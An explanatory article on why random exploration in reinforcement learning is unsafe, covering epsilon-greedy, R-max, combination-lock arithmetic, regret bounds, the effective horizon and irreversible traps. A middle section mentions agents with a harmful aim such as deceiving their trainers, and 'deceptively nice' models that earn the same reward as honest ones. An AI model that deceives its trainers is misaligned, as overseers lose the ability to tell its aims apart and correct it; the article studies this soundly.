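# Why random exploration is unsafe for AI systems in the real world, and how the risk grows with task complexity

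## What exploration is, and three claims about its dangers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns what to do by acting and observing the consequences. The system receives numerical scores, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that actions with high scores become more frequent. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, control robots, choose advertisements and train language models. To learn this way, the system must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. Exploration creates a safety problem because an action taken to learn something has the same effects on the world as any other action.

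A household cleaning robot with wheels and an arm illustrates the basic terms. The robot is the *agent*, a system that observes, acts, and may learn from the results. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the robot's position, its battery charge, the dirt on the floor, and the cat on the rug. At each step the robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward ten centimetres, and receives a *reward*, perhaps one point for every clean patch and minus five for a collision. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action. A policy may fix a single action for each state, or it may give each action a probability, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) writes as π(a|s) for action a in state s. An *episode* is one run of the task, here a cleaning round that begins and ends at the charging dock.

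The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the task runs or rewards count. A designer can fix this number, or shrink later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, setting γ to 1 − 1/T makes an agent look roughly T steps ahead. If the robot acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps, or two seconds, so a battery that will run flat in an hour has almost no effect on its choices.

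Now suppose the robot can clean the kitchen either by spiralling outward from the centre or by driving in parallel lanes. On the first day the spiral earned 6 points and the lanes earned 4, because someone had left a chair in the way. A robot with a *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the higher estimate, will spiral from then on. The lanes might average 9 points without the chair, but their estimate stays at 4 because the robot never tries them again. *Learning to Play* gives the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who memorises the first route to the supermarket and never tries another. A detour takes some extra time once, but finding a shorter route saves time on every later trip. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge in order to learn about them.

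### Random, optimistic and coherent exploration

The simplest exploration method is *ε-greedy*. At each step, the agent picks uniformly at random among all its actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With ε at 0.1 and ten actions available, it takes the best-looking action 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. The method is appealing largely because it requires no understanding of the task. Unless the designer lowers ε over time, the agent keeps trying every action at the same rate, however much data it has collected.

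Wheel speeds and arm angles vary continuously, so designers often explore them by adding noise. The policy computes the command that looks best, and the program adds a new small random number to it at each step. If the policy outputs 0.30 metres per second, the wheels might receive 0.33 at one step and 0.28 at the next. Over a second or two, most of the noise cancels out, and the robot jitters around its usual path.

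A policy that already gives each action a probability explores whenever the agent samples from it. One way to set the probabilities is Boltzmann exploration, which makes each of them proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the action's estimated reward and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the choices spread. Murphy compares this with ε-greedy for two actions, with ε at 0.1 and τ at 1. In each of his examples, ε-greedy picks the worse-looking action 5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration picks it 12% of the time when the estimates are 4 and 6, as they were for the robot's lanes and spiral, 45% when they are 4.9 and 5.1, and almost never when they are 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration therefore makes the agent less likely to repeat actions that have already gone badly, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous action the agent has never tried, because the estimate for that action is only a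 guess. Many newer algorithms learn the action probabilities directly, often with a bonus that keeps them from concentrating on one action too early. Language models also sample, drawing the next fragment of text from probabilities that the network computes.

All of this is *random exploration*, meaning exploration by chance at each step, with no plan linking the steps. The result is what Murphy calls "dithering". An ε-greedy robot at the living-room door may take one random step into an unfamiliar hallway, but on the next step it most likely turns back to whatever looked best before. Its chance of reaching the far end shrinks exponentially with the number of steps needed. This matters most when the task has a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only after a long correct sequence of actions. Murphy describes a simple fix, εz-greedy, which repeats the randomly chosen action for a random number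 of steps, so a robot that happens to draw "forward" can drive the length of the hallway.

That is a simple form of *coherent exploration*, which follows one plan, goal or direction over many steps. More elaborate methods keep several different estimates of each action's value, pick one at random at the start of an episode, and act on it until the episode ends.

R-max, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, explores through optimism instead of random choice. It starts by assuming that every action in every state returns the maximum reward (*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent counts its visits, and *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains how the agent uses these counts to classify states as known or unknown. It assigns known states the reward it has observed and unknown states the maximum. The agent then plans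 the route with the highest expected total reward, follows it, and updates its counts. If a step can earn at most one point and γ is 0.95, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 points. The agent therefore expects high rewards from untried actions until it has tried them often enough to learn their actual rewards. Because it plans several steps ahead to reach what it has not tried, R-max counts as coherent exploration under the definition above.

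At the top of a staircase, the robot has no data on driving over the edge, so the algorithm values that action at 20 points, at least as highly as any amount of vacuuming. If the threshold is five visits, the action keeps that value until the robot has driven over the edge five times. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) reverses the rule and calls the result R-min, which gives the worst possible value to any action with too few records. That suits its purpose of learning from recorded data without any new trials. A robot using R-min in a house would avoid the stairs, but it would also avoid the parallel lanes.

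### What changes outside a game

In a simulator, the robot that drove off the stairs reappears on its dock a moment later. Training programs rely on such resets constantly. When an episode reaches a terminal state, from which nothing further happens, a new one begins from a fresh starting point. A house has no reset, so the robot stays broken at the bottom of the stairs, and it may have landed on someone.

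Without a restart, a terminal state becomes a *trap*, a state from which the agent cannot return to where it could do well. Even an undamaged robot can be trapped, if it pushes the bathroom door shut behind it and cannot open doors. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) illustrates this in a small grid world whose map the agent uncovers as it moves. An explorer adapted from R-max goes greedily for unseen squares. Its second move happens to be safe, but its third gets it stuck. The paper's own explorer first checks whether it could get back. It rules out a harmless diagonal move until it has seen more of the map. When the required probability of return is set to 1, it also refuses to go east, where there is much more to discover, but it goes when the setting is lower. This kind of caution reduces what the agent learns, so someone has to decide how much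 information to give up for safety.

*Single-step harm* is damage that one wrong action can cause, such as sweeping a glass off a table. *Multi-step harm* is damage that requires a particular sequence of actions. To flood the flat, for example, the robot must put the plug in the sink, open the tap and leave it running. *Exploration risk* is the probability and size of harm caused by exploratory actions while the agent learns. It excludes harm the agent causes later by following a policy it has finished learning.

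### The argument of 2016

The claims examined in the following sections go back to a few paragraphs in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most public discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. The paper instead listed five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems. One of these problems was safe exploration, illustrated with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is a very bad idea.

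The argument starts from the premise that every autonomous learner must sometimes explore, and so must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand well. In an Atari game, the worst that can happen is that the agent loses some score or its character takes some damage. Elsewhere, a bad choice may destroy the agent or leave it stuck. Robot helicopters may fly into the ground, and industrial control systems could cause serious trouble. Amodei and colleagues observe that ε-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid such situations. They add that exploration that stays coherent over long periods could have even greater potential for harm, because a coherently chosen bad policy "may be more insidious than mere random actions". They make this claim tentatively and support it with no experiment or proof.

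In the next example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The example is meant to suggest that an agent could often predict which experiments are dangerous without running them.

In practice, designers often write the prediction by hand. When a helicopter that is learning to fly gets too close to the ground, for example, a fixed routine can override its policy and spin up the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues agree that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that it extends to an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. The list of possible failures in such a large task could be very long, and designers cannot write down every disaster beforehand.

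The paper also surveys remedies. An agent can learn from expert demonstrations, practise in a simulator, or explore freely only where it could recover from even the worst action, as a quadcopter can when it flies high enough. It can also rely on a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that it can ask or hand control to. For example, a quadcopter can safely dive towards the ground if a trusted policy can pull it out of the dive in time. A human mentor won't always work, because the agent may need to check too many actions or act too fast for a person to judge them.

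### Two meanings of "safe exploration"

In most machine learning research, safe exploration means that the agent makes no mistakes while it learns. By that standard, ε-greedy is unsafe wherever there are traps. Some AI safety researchers instead ask whether the agent has a harmful aim while it explores, such as deceiving the people who train it.

Exploration can be separate from a robot's ordinary policy. An ε-greedy robot's random actions come from a random number generator and serve no aim. If its ordinary policy is safe, the remaining task is the standard engineering job of putting it in surroundings that tolerate occasional random actions. This separation disappears when the learned policy decides what to investigate, because the same network then does both the exploring and the ordinary work. A robot that searches a new flat for the rooms it must clean is exploring to further whatever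 goal it has learned. If that goal is wrong, better exploration makes the robot more effective at pursuing it and gives the robot no reason to find out what its owner wanted.

One reply is that this argument conflates exploration within an episode with exploration across episodes. Across training episodes, a human-designed algorithm usually determines how the agent varies its behaviour. The learned policy explores only within an episode, when it gathers information about the flat it is in. The reply holds for most current training, but the boundary is less clear for a system that keeps learning in use, without distinct episodes. The word "accident" is also ambiguous, because an outcome the engineer never intended may be what the learned policy was steering towards.

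Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, extend the concern to language models. They distinguish action exploration (what a model does during training) from motivation exploration (why it does it). By motivations they mean internal features that shape behaviour across many situations, without claiming that models feel desires. A nice model and a deceptively nice one can behave identically in training and earn identical rewards, so the reward signal does little to distinguish them. They call the existing evidence for their proposal suggestive and say that no result cleanly separates the effect of motivations from that of actions.

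### Task complexity and the three claims

"Complex" can mean several things, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another. *Task complexity* here stands for four separate quantities:

- the horizon: one sweep of the kitchen, or a month of keeping the house;
- the number of available actions, which jumps when the robot gets an arm;
- the number of distinct hazards, such as stairs, sockets, bleach and a sleeping infant;
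- the share of mistakes that nobody can undo.

These do not have to increase together. A task in a padded room can have a long horizon and almost no hazards. Operating a single valve in a chemical plant may involve only two actions, one of them irreversible.

The first claim is that random exploration fails as tasks grow. With a longer horizon or more available actions, an agent that randomly varies its behaviour at each step stops finding the rewards it needs to learn from. Amodei and colleagues do not argue for this claim. They take for granted that more sophisticated strategies exist and cite work on them. The claim is about usefulness, and an agent that fails in this way may or may not also do damage.

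A second claim is that random exploration is dangerous outside simulators, and that the danger grows as hazards multiply and fewer mistakes can be undone. The 2016 paper states the first half almost outright in its examples of helicopters and control systems, and its doubts about hard-coded safeguards suggest the second.

The third claim is that coherent pursuit of randomly chosen goals can do more harm than random actions. It builds on the remark about insidious policies but goes further. A *random-goal agent* competently pursues a goal drawn at random, and it keeps pursuing that goal, whereas a coherent explorer follows a plan to learn something and can drop the plan once it has the results. If the random-goal agent's goal happens to require water on the kitchen floor, it will put in the plug, open the tap and leave it running, a sequence that a robot acting at random would rarely complete.

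## Theory: why random actions stop finding rewards as tasks grow

The claim that random exploration fails as tasks grow rests mainly on a small worked example, the *combination lock*. The agent starts at one end of a chain of positions. At each position, one of its two actions moves it forward and the other sends it to a dead end, where it stays until the episode is over. The only reward is at the far end, so the agent must choose correctly H times in a row. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), Jin, Bubeck and colleagues trace the example back at least to a 1993 paper by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons.

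### The arithmetic of the lock

Suppose the agent chooses between two actions by coin toss at every step. Each choice is right with probability 1/2, so the whole sequence of H steps is right with probability 2^-H, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten steps and about 1 in a million for twenty. With A actions per step, the probability is A^-H. The agent then needs A^H episodes on average to reach its first success, and each extra step multiplies that number by A.

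Failed attempts don't bring success any sooner, because an episode that goes wrong at the last step earns zero, just like one that goes wrong at the first. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates those estimates from experience. Jin and colleagues show that if all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent happens to open the lock. Until then, ε-greedy has no basis for preferring one action over another. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) makes the same point about a chain on which the agent can step left or right. Until the agent first reaches the last state, ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration both amount to choosing uniformly at random.

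Random actions are even less likely to reach a distant reward when the agent has learned to prefer the wrong action. If every dead end holds a small reward, and later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones, the agent soon learns to turn off at every position. To go forward, it must then deviate from its best guess, and ε-greedy picks any particular other action with probability ε/A, where A is the number of actions. The probability of going forward k times in a row is therefore (ε/A)^k. With two actions and ε at 0.1, that is 0.05 for one step and about 1 in 10 trillion for ten.

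| Steps | Coin tosses (2 actions) | Uniform choice (10 actions) | ε-greedy, wrong at every step (2 actions, ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 10^13 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^26 |

The cleaning robot acts ten times a second, so a ten-step attempt takes one second. If it chose each action by coin toss, it would open the lock after about 17 minutes on average. If it used ε-greedy and its value estimates favored the wrong action at every step, it would take more than 300,000 years on average.

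An agent that is wrong at only some steps is more likely to find the reward. If it has guessed wrong at k of the H steps, its chance is (ε/A)^k × (1 − ε + ε/A)^(H−k). For ten steps, this is about 1 in 600 with two wrong guesses and 1 in 11,500 with three. So ε-greedy is more likely to find the reward here than coin tossing only if the agent has at most two steps to correct.

The lock is hard for random exploration, but not for every algorithm. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a short proof for R-max, the optimistic planner, in deterministic tasks. In each episode, R-max either already follows an optimal policy or tries at least one action in one state for the first time, so it needs no more episodes than there are state-action pairs. A twenty-step lock has 22 states and two actions, so R-max needs at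 most 44 episodes, compared with about a million for an agent that chooses actions by coin toss.

Some tasks are too hard for any method. Suppose that each sequence of actions leads to a different final place, and only one of the A^H places holds a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any algorithm then needs roughly A^H/2 episodes in the worst case to have an even chance of finding it. Failure on such tasks is not specific to random exploration, but random exploration also fails on locks, where remembering which doors it has tried would be enough to succeed.

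The benchmark *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes this test as a task called "deep sea", an N-by-N grid on which a dithering agent should need about 2^N episodes. Each run lasts 10,000 episodes, and N goes from 10 to 50 in steps of two. From N = 14 upwards, 2^N exceeds 10,000, so a dithering agent would succeed only by luck.

### From slow to hopeless

ε-greedy works fairly well in a task with only one step, called a *bandit* problem. The agent picks one of A actions, receives a noisy reward, and faces the same choice again in the next round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who chooses a treatment for each new patient and sees only how that patient responds to that treatment.

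The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total expected reward the agent loses by not taking the best action every time. If the best treatment scores 0.75 on average and the doctor gives one that averages 0.5, regret rises by 0.25. An agent whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, never gets better. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

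A purely greedy agent can fail even here, as the cleaning robot did when it gave up on parallel lanes. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one treatment always scores 0.5, while the other scores 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. If the agent tries each treatment once, it has a one-in-four chance of seeing the better one fail. It then gives every later patient the worse treatment, losing an average of 0.25 each time.

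ε-greedy avoids this at a price that one can work out. After t rounds, the agent has tried each action at random about εt/A times, so its estimates are off by roughly √(A/(εt)). Added up over T rounds, those errors cost about √(AT/ε). The random actions themselves cost at most εT. Raising ε reduces the first cost and increases the second, and the two balance when ε is about (A/T)^(1/3). Total regret is then of order A^(1/3) × T^(2/3), leaving out logarithmic factors.

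With eight treatments and a million patients, that means an ε of 0.02 and a regret of around 20,000, or 0.02 per patient. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, does better. It adds an uncertainty margin to each action's estimated reward, then takes the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as data come in. UCB's regret is of order √(AT), here about 2,800. The regret of ε-greedy is roughly seven times larger, which is wasteful but not disastrous.

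Useful data arrive less often in longer tasks. In the bandit, any single random action returns an informative reward. In a lock where the agent's guess is wrong at every step, the agent needs H lucky actions in a row to get an informative reward, so t episodes yield about t × (ε/A)^H useful observations, compared with t × ε/A in the bandit.

In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) prove that a well-tuned ε-greedy agent has regret of order at most T^((H+1)/(H+2)) over T episodes of H steps. For H = 1 this is the familiar T^(2/3). To halve its average regret per episode under this bound, the agent needs 2^(H+2) times as many episodes, which is 8 times as many for one step, 4,096 times for ten, and about 4 million times for twenty.

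Jin and colleagues show that an agent sometimes can't do much better than this upper limit. In their version of the lock, the agent has to enter the combination during the first half of the episode and collects its reward in the second. Starting from zero estimates, ε-greedy Q-learning loses the whole reward of H/2 in practically every episode until it has played about A^(H/2) episodes. With four actions and twenty steps, that is again about a million. With a UCB-style margin, Q-learning has regret that grows as √T, multiplied only by modest powers of H and of the numbers of states and actions. The learning rule is largely the same, so the exploration method accounts for most of the difference.

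*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two faults in how agents explore. The first is retrying every action however much data has come in. An agent could fix this by trying an action only when the immediate result would be informative, but its learning time can still grow exponentially because of the second fault, which is ignoring information that arrives only after several steps. In a lock, the first correct step is worth taking because it may let the agent learn something much later. Osband and colleagues reserve the name *deep exploration* for methods that plan for this delayed information and accept losses over several steps to get it.

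### Random steps cancel

A second difficulty arises even without dead ends. Suppose the robot is in a long hallway and at each step moves ten centimetres forward or back with equal probability. Its position after n steps, measured in steps from the start, is the sum of n independent numbers, each +1 or −1. Squaring that sum gives n terms equal to 1, plus cross terms that average out to zero, so the mean squared distance is n and the typical distance is √n. After 100 steps the robot is typically about ten steps, or one metre, from where it started, whereas driving straight would have taken it ten metres. To wander ten metres it needs on the order of 10,000 steps, which at ten steps a second takes about 17 minutes.

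This slowdown is much milder than the lock's. Doubling the distance quadruples the time, however long the hallway already is. But *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, citing 1991 work by Whitehead, reports that the time needed to explore by random walk grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Both can be true because open floor is an easy case. A random walk becomes exponentially slow when something keeps returning the agent to where it came from.

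A greedy policy can do this. If the policy rates going back to the living room as the best action, and ε is 0.1, the robot steps back with probability 0.95 and forward with probability 0.05. Each extra step of distance makes the journey about 19 times longer. A deadline has a similar effect. A robot that moves at random and has 100 steps to reach a point 50 steps away, twice the minimum, will get there about once in 2.7 million attempts.

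Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) hypothesize in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that this lack of persistence is the main limitation of ε-greedy. Their remedy is εz-greedy, the simple fix that Murphy describes. Many ways of choosing how long to repeat each random action helped across a large set of tasks, and some of the best came from ecological models of animal foraging. The square-root law suggests why repetition helps. If the robot holds each random direction for L steps, it makes n/L independent moves of length L and typically ends up √(nL) steps away. With L = 25, 10,000 steps take it about 500 steps from the start instead of 100.

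Repeating actions helps only if the route to the reward has long stretches of the same action, so it doesn't help with a lock whose correct sequence is an arbitrary mixture of left and right.

### Breadcrumbs, helpful and otherwise

The theory so far predicts that ε-greedy will rarely work in long tasks, yet many of the best-known systems in the field have used it or something equally simple. Dann and colleagues set out to explain when it does work. They call ε-greedy, Boltzmann exploration and added noise *myopic* because these methods mostly try small departures from the current policy.

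Their measure, the *myopic exploration gap*, compares the agent's current policy with a better one. Two things matter: how much more reward the better policy earns, and how rarely the agent strays onto its route. In tasks with a manageable number of states, the second quantity is a factor c. It is the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither the better policy nor the current one visits any state and action more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap, written α, is

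α = (reward of the better policy − reward of the current policy) / √c,

taking whichever better policy makes this largest. The number of episodes that the agent wastes on bad policies grows in proportion to 1/α², apart from factors for the size of the task. Dann and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so for some tasks that dependence is unavoidable.

The choice of "whichever better policy" matters because an agent can improve in small steps, finding one improvement close to what it already does and then another close to that. It doesn't have to find the best policy by chance straight away.

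They illustrate this with a small grid on which the agent has 13 steps to get from start to goal, just enough for a route with no detours. The layout and the best route are the same in every version, and only the rewards differ. In the *sparse* version, the goal gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. For many poor policies the gap is ½ × (ε/A)^(H/2), so 1/α² is 4 × (A/ε)^H. With four directions (A = 4), 13 steps (H = 13) and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10^21.

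In the *helpful* version, the shortest route has a breadcrumb every B squares, worth 1/(2H) the first time the agent reaches it. Any suboptimal policy now misses at least one crumb or the goal, and could reach it by changing at most B actions, so the exponent drops from H to B. With a crumb every two squares, the task is as long as before, but the agent can explore it two steps at a time. 1/α² is then at most about 1.1 million.

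The *distracting* version also has crumbs, but they lead away from the goal into a corner. The agent quickly learns to follow them because each crumb is near the last. Once it collects them all, no small change improves its score, and the gap falls back to that of the sparse version. The agent then needs exponentially many episodes to discover the right route. It has the same wrong opinion as in the combination lock, but here it learned that opinion from rewards a designer might have added in good faith.

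Like rewards, state transitions can make exploration easy. If all actions lead to nearly the same next states, every policy visits much the same states, so the agent sees what it needs whatever it does. Dann and colleagues show that the exponential term then disappears. In the extreme case, actions have no effect on the next state, and the long task is a sequence of bandit problems.

One of their examples shows that an ε-greedy agent can succeed for reasons that have little to do with its random actions. The task is a tree with two branches at every level and a reward at one leaf. They re-scored it so that the agent gets +1 for a correct first turn and −1 for a wrong turn after that, which leaves the total for every policy unchanged. If the agent's value estimates start at 0, it solves the re-scored task in about H/ε episodes, or 200 for H = 20 and ε = 0.1. If they start at −1, it needs at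 least about 2^(H−2) episodes, more than 260,000. Starting at 0 is optimistic in this task because it makes every untried branch look better than a known mistake, so the agent explores through optimism, much as R-max does.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues started instead with tasks on which random exploration is known to succeed or fail. They assembled 155 tasks from Atari games, the Procgen collection of video games and the MiniGrid puzzles, shortened to between 10 and 200 steps. For each task, a program recorded what every action did in every reachable state.

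With these complete tables they could calculate each action's value *under random play*, which is the average score of an agent that takes the action once and then acts uniformly at random until the end. In about two-thirds of the tasks, the action with the highest value under random play was also the best action for a perfect player. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 tasks that had this property, but in only 15 of the 51 that did not.

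Random play can guide learning if the lock rewards partial progress. Suppose the lock has twenty steps and gives one point for each correct step before the first mistake, with all points awarded at the end of the episode. After a correct first action, random play earns an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or nearly two points. After a wrong first action it earns nothing, so a few trials are enough to tell the two actions apart. The agent can then fix the first step and test the second in the same way, without ever having to guess all twenty steps correctly in a row.

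In the original lock, the correct first action also has the higher average reward, but the averages are 1 in 524,288 and zero, so the agent would have to play about half a million times to notice the difference. The modified lock would be just as easy if it gave all its points at the end, because the total would still reflect each correct step. The original is harder because it gives no reward unless all twenty steps are correct.

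The *effective horizon* measures this. It is based on an agent that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m rounds of random play, and keeps the first action of the best sequence, repeating this for each step of the task. The effective horizon is E = k + log_A(m), using the k and m that need the fewest steps to give at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The agent takes H² × A^E steps in total, so E replaces H in the exponent. The effective horizon is about H for the original lock but hardly grows with H for the modified one.

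For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case formula predicts about 10^25 steps of training. Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at no more than 10.2, which gives an estimate of about 180 million. PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective-horizon estimate is therefore about 100 times too high, compared with more than 10^18 times for the worst-case formula.

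Across the whole collection, the effective horizon ranked tasks by difficulty for PPO with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. In 86% of cases, it also correctly predicted whether PPO would find an optimal policy. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added chance to the same 155 tasks by giving the previous action a 25% probability of repeating at every step. In more than half of these tasks, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible score.

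These results are good evidence about benchmarks but weaker evidence about other tasks. Calculating the effective horizon requires the complete table of a task, so nobody can calculate it before trying a new one. Laidlaw and colleagues also excluded versions with more than 100 million states. Games are also likely to be easier than many other tasks for random exploration, because few people would play a game that gave beginners no points until they had done everything right.

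The two measures sometimes disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a task with two long routes, where the left one pays a point at every step and the right one pays one point less in total. The task's effective horizon is 1, because comparing the first rewards is enough to choose correctly. The bound of Dann and colleagues is exponential, because it must cover an agent that has settled on the right-hand route and could improve only by switching completely. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as a defect, and it is one for predicting benchmark results, but the pessimistic bound is useful for judging how badly an agent could get stuck. The two measures agree on the task with misleading breadcrumbs, because random play finds the crumbs far more often than the goal.

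### What makes a task hard for random exploration

The first claim therefore holds for only some kinds of task growth. Adding steps does little harm if each correct step counts toward the score, even when the points arrive late. But if success requires every step to be right and partial success earns nothing, the chance that random actions find the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. Having more actions to choose from makes this worse, since A is the base of the exponential, but the number of actions also matters much less when the agent can discover the right ones one at a time.

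Random exploration can also fail in a fairly short task if a smaller, easier reward leads the agent away from the main one, or if something wipes out its progress after a mistake, such as a dead end, a deadline or a policy that keeps returning it to its starting point. A month of keeping a house clean, with points for every clean patch, may be easier to explore than a ten-step procedure for resetting a boiler.

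The chance of success also depends on what the agent already knows. A^-H applies to an agent that knows nothing and chooses uniformly. If training on human examples has taught the agent to pick the right action nine times out of ten, it completes a twenty-step lock in 12% of attempts, and random variation around that policy gives it plenty of successes to learn from. At 200 steps, the same agent succeeds less than once in a billion attempts. Prior training makes longer tasks feasible, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps unless the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration will matter in practice as more systems build on pre-trained models.

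## Theory: how the chance of an irreversible mistake grows

Slow exploration only wastes time when a failed attempt does no lasting harm. But if some failures are permanent, the agent has to find the reward before it has an accident, and every extra attempt adds to the risk.

Take an ε-greedy agent whose best-looking actions are always safe, and suppose that a uniformly random action is fatal with probability p. Each step is then fatal with probability εp. The agent survives one step with probability 1 − εp and T steps with probability (1 − εp)^T, so the chance of disaster within T steps is

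1 − (1 − εp)^T.

With ε at 0.1 and p at 0.001, one step in 10,000 is fatal on average. The chance of disaster is about 10% within 1,000 steps, 63% within 10,000 and 99.995% within 100,000. At ten steps a second, the cleaning robot reaches these step counts in 100 seconds, 17 minutes and just under three hours. While the chance of disaster is small, it is close to T × εp, so doubling the horizon T roughly doubles it.

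The formula uses the same risk for every step, but a robot is safer in the middle of a carpet than at the top of the stairs. If step t is fatal with probability r_t, given that the agent has survived until then, the chance of surviving all T steps is (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_T). This version does not require the steps to be independent. Both versions are mainly useful for harm that a single action can cause, because random actions rarely complete a long harmful sequence.

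Designers often lower ε over time, which greatly reduces the risk. If ε is 1/t at step t and p is still 0.001, the risk over the first million steps is only about 1.4%. It still approaches 100%, but it doesn't reach 50% until roughly step 10^301. With ε at 1/t², the risk over an unlimited lifetime stays below 0.2%, but the agent takes fewer than two random actions on average in that time. With a constant p, disaster is eventually certain under any schedule unless the random actions stop, and the agent may then miss whatever it has not yet found.

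### Searching for a reward before an accident

Suppose the agent tries to open an H-step lock by choosing each step with a coin toss. Each attempt succeeds with probability q = 2^-H, destroys the agent with probability d = 0.01, and otherwise changes nothing. Attempts that change nothing only cause delay, so the agent succeeds before it is destroyed with probability q/(q + d). If someone replaces each destroyed agent, an average of d/q agents are destroyed before the first success.

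| Steps in the lock | Chance of success before destruction | Agents lost on average before first success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 8.9% | 10 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 10,500 |

The danger of a single attempt is the same in every row, so the losses grow because longer locks need more attempts. If the danger came from each step instead, a twenty-step attempt would be at most about twice as risky as a ten-step one, a small change compared with the thousandfold increase in search time.

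The table's figures also hold only if the agent learns nothing from its failures. R-max opens a twenty-step lock within 44 episodes, so at a 1% risk per episode it has at least a 64% chance of opening the lock before anything irreversible happens. This calculation applies if the risk is the same whatever the agent does, as with a battery that catches fire in one run out of a hundred. If the danger comes from an untried action, R-max may seek out that action, as it did at the top of the stairs.

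### More hazards, more accidents

If an agent can recognise a hazard only by triggering it, finding m unrelated hazards takes at least m accidents.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses a rule that achieves this minimum. The agent chooses among K options, M of which sometimes cause damage, and permanently drops an option the first time it causes damage. Suppose the robot has 20 cleaning products and five of them stain the floor on one use in ten. If it picks at random among the products it has not dropped, it will stain the floor exactly five times, once for each harmful product. Finding all five takes about 390 uses on average, of which about 50 are uses of harmful products. An agent that kept choosing uniformly among all 20 would keep staining the floor about once every 40 uses.

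The rule works because the robot only has to decide whether each product is safe, which is easier than finding the best one. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of times an agent uses unsafe options stays finite, however long it runs. But the rule only works if the owner accepts no damage at all. If the owner accepts a stain on one use in a hundred, one stain no longer proves that a product is unsafe, and the robot needs to see several before it can confidently drop the product. Damage that appears late also does more harm, because the robot may repeat the mistake before it sees the first result.

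This assumes that the robot survives its accidents. If each accident destroys the robot, learning the five lessons takes five robots, provided that each replacement is given the records of the earlier ones.

Generalisation reduces the number of accidents a robot needs to learn which hazards to avoid. If the five harmful products are all acids, and the robot can tell an acid from its label, one stain may be enough to teach it to avoid all five. If m hazards fall into g recognisable families, the robot needs about g accidents instead of m, and it needs none for any hazard the designer describes in advance. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safe exploration usually depends on this kind of generalisation, because the agent must learn about a dangerous place before visiting it. Most methods of the time treated the uncertainty about each place as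 separate, which simplified the calculations but prevented the agent from learning about one place by visiting another.

An agent can also learn to avoid a fatal accident from a mild one, as when someone becomes careful about food after a bout of food poisoning. The risk therefore depends less on the total number of hazards than on how many are unlike anything the agent has met or been told about.

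### Ergodicity: assuming that mistakes are reversible

Most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In an ergodic environment, as Moldovan and Abbeel put it, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Any environment with a trap violates this assumption.

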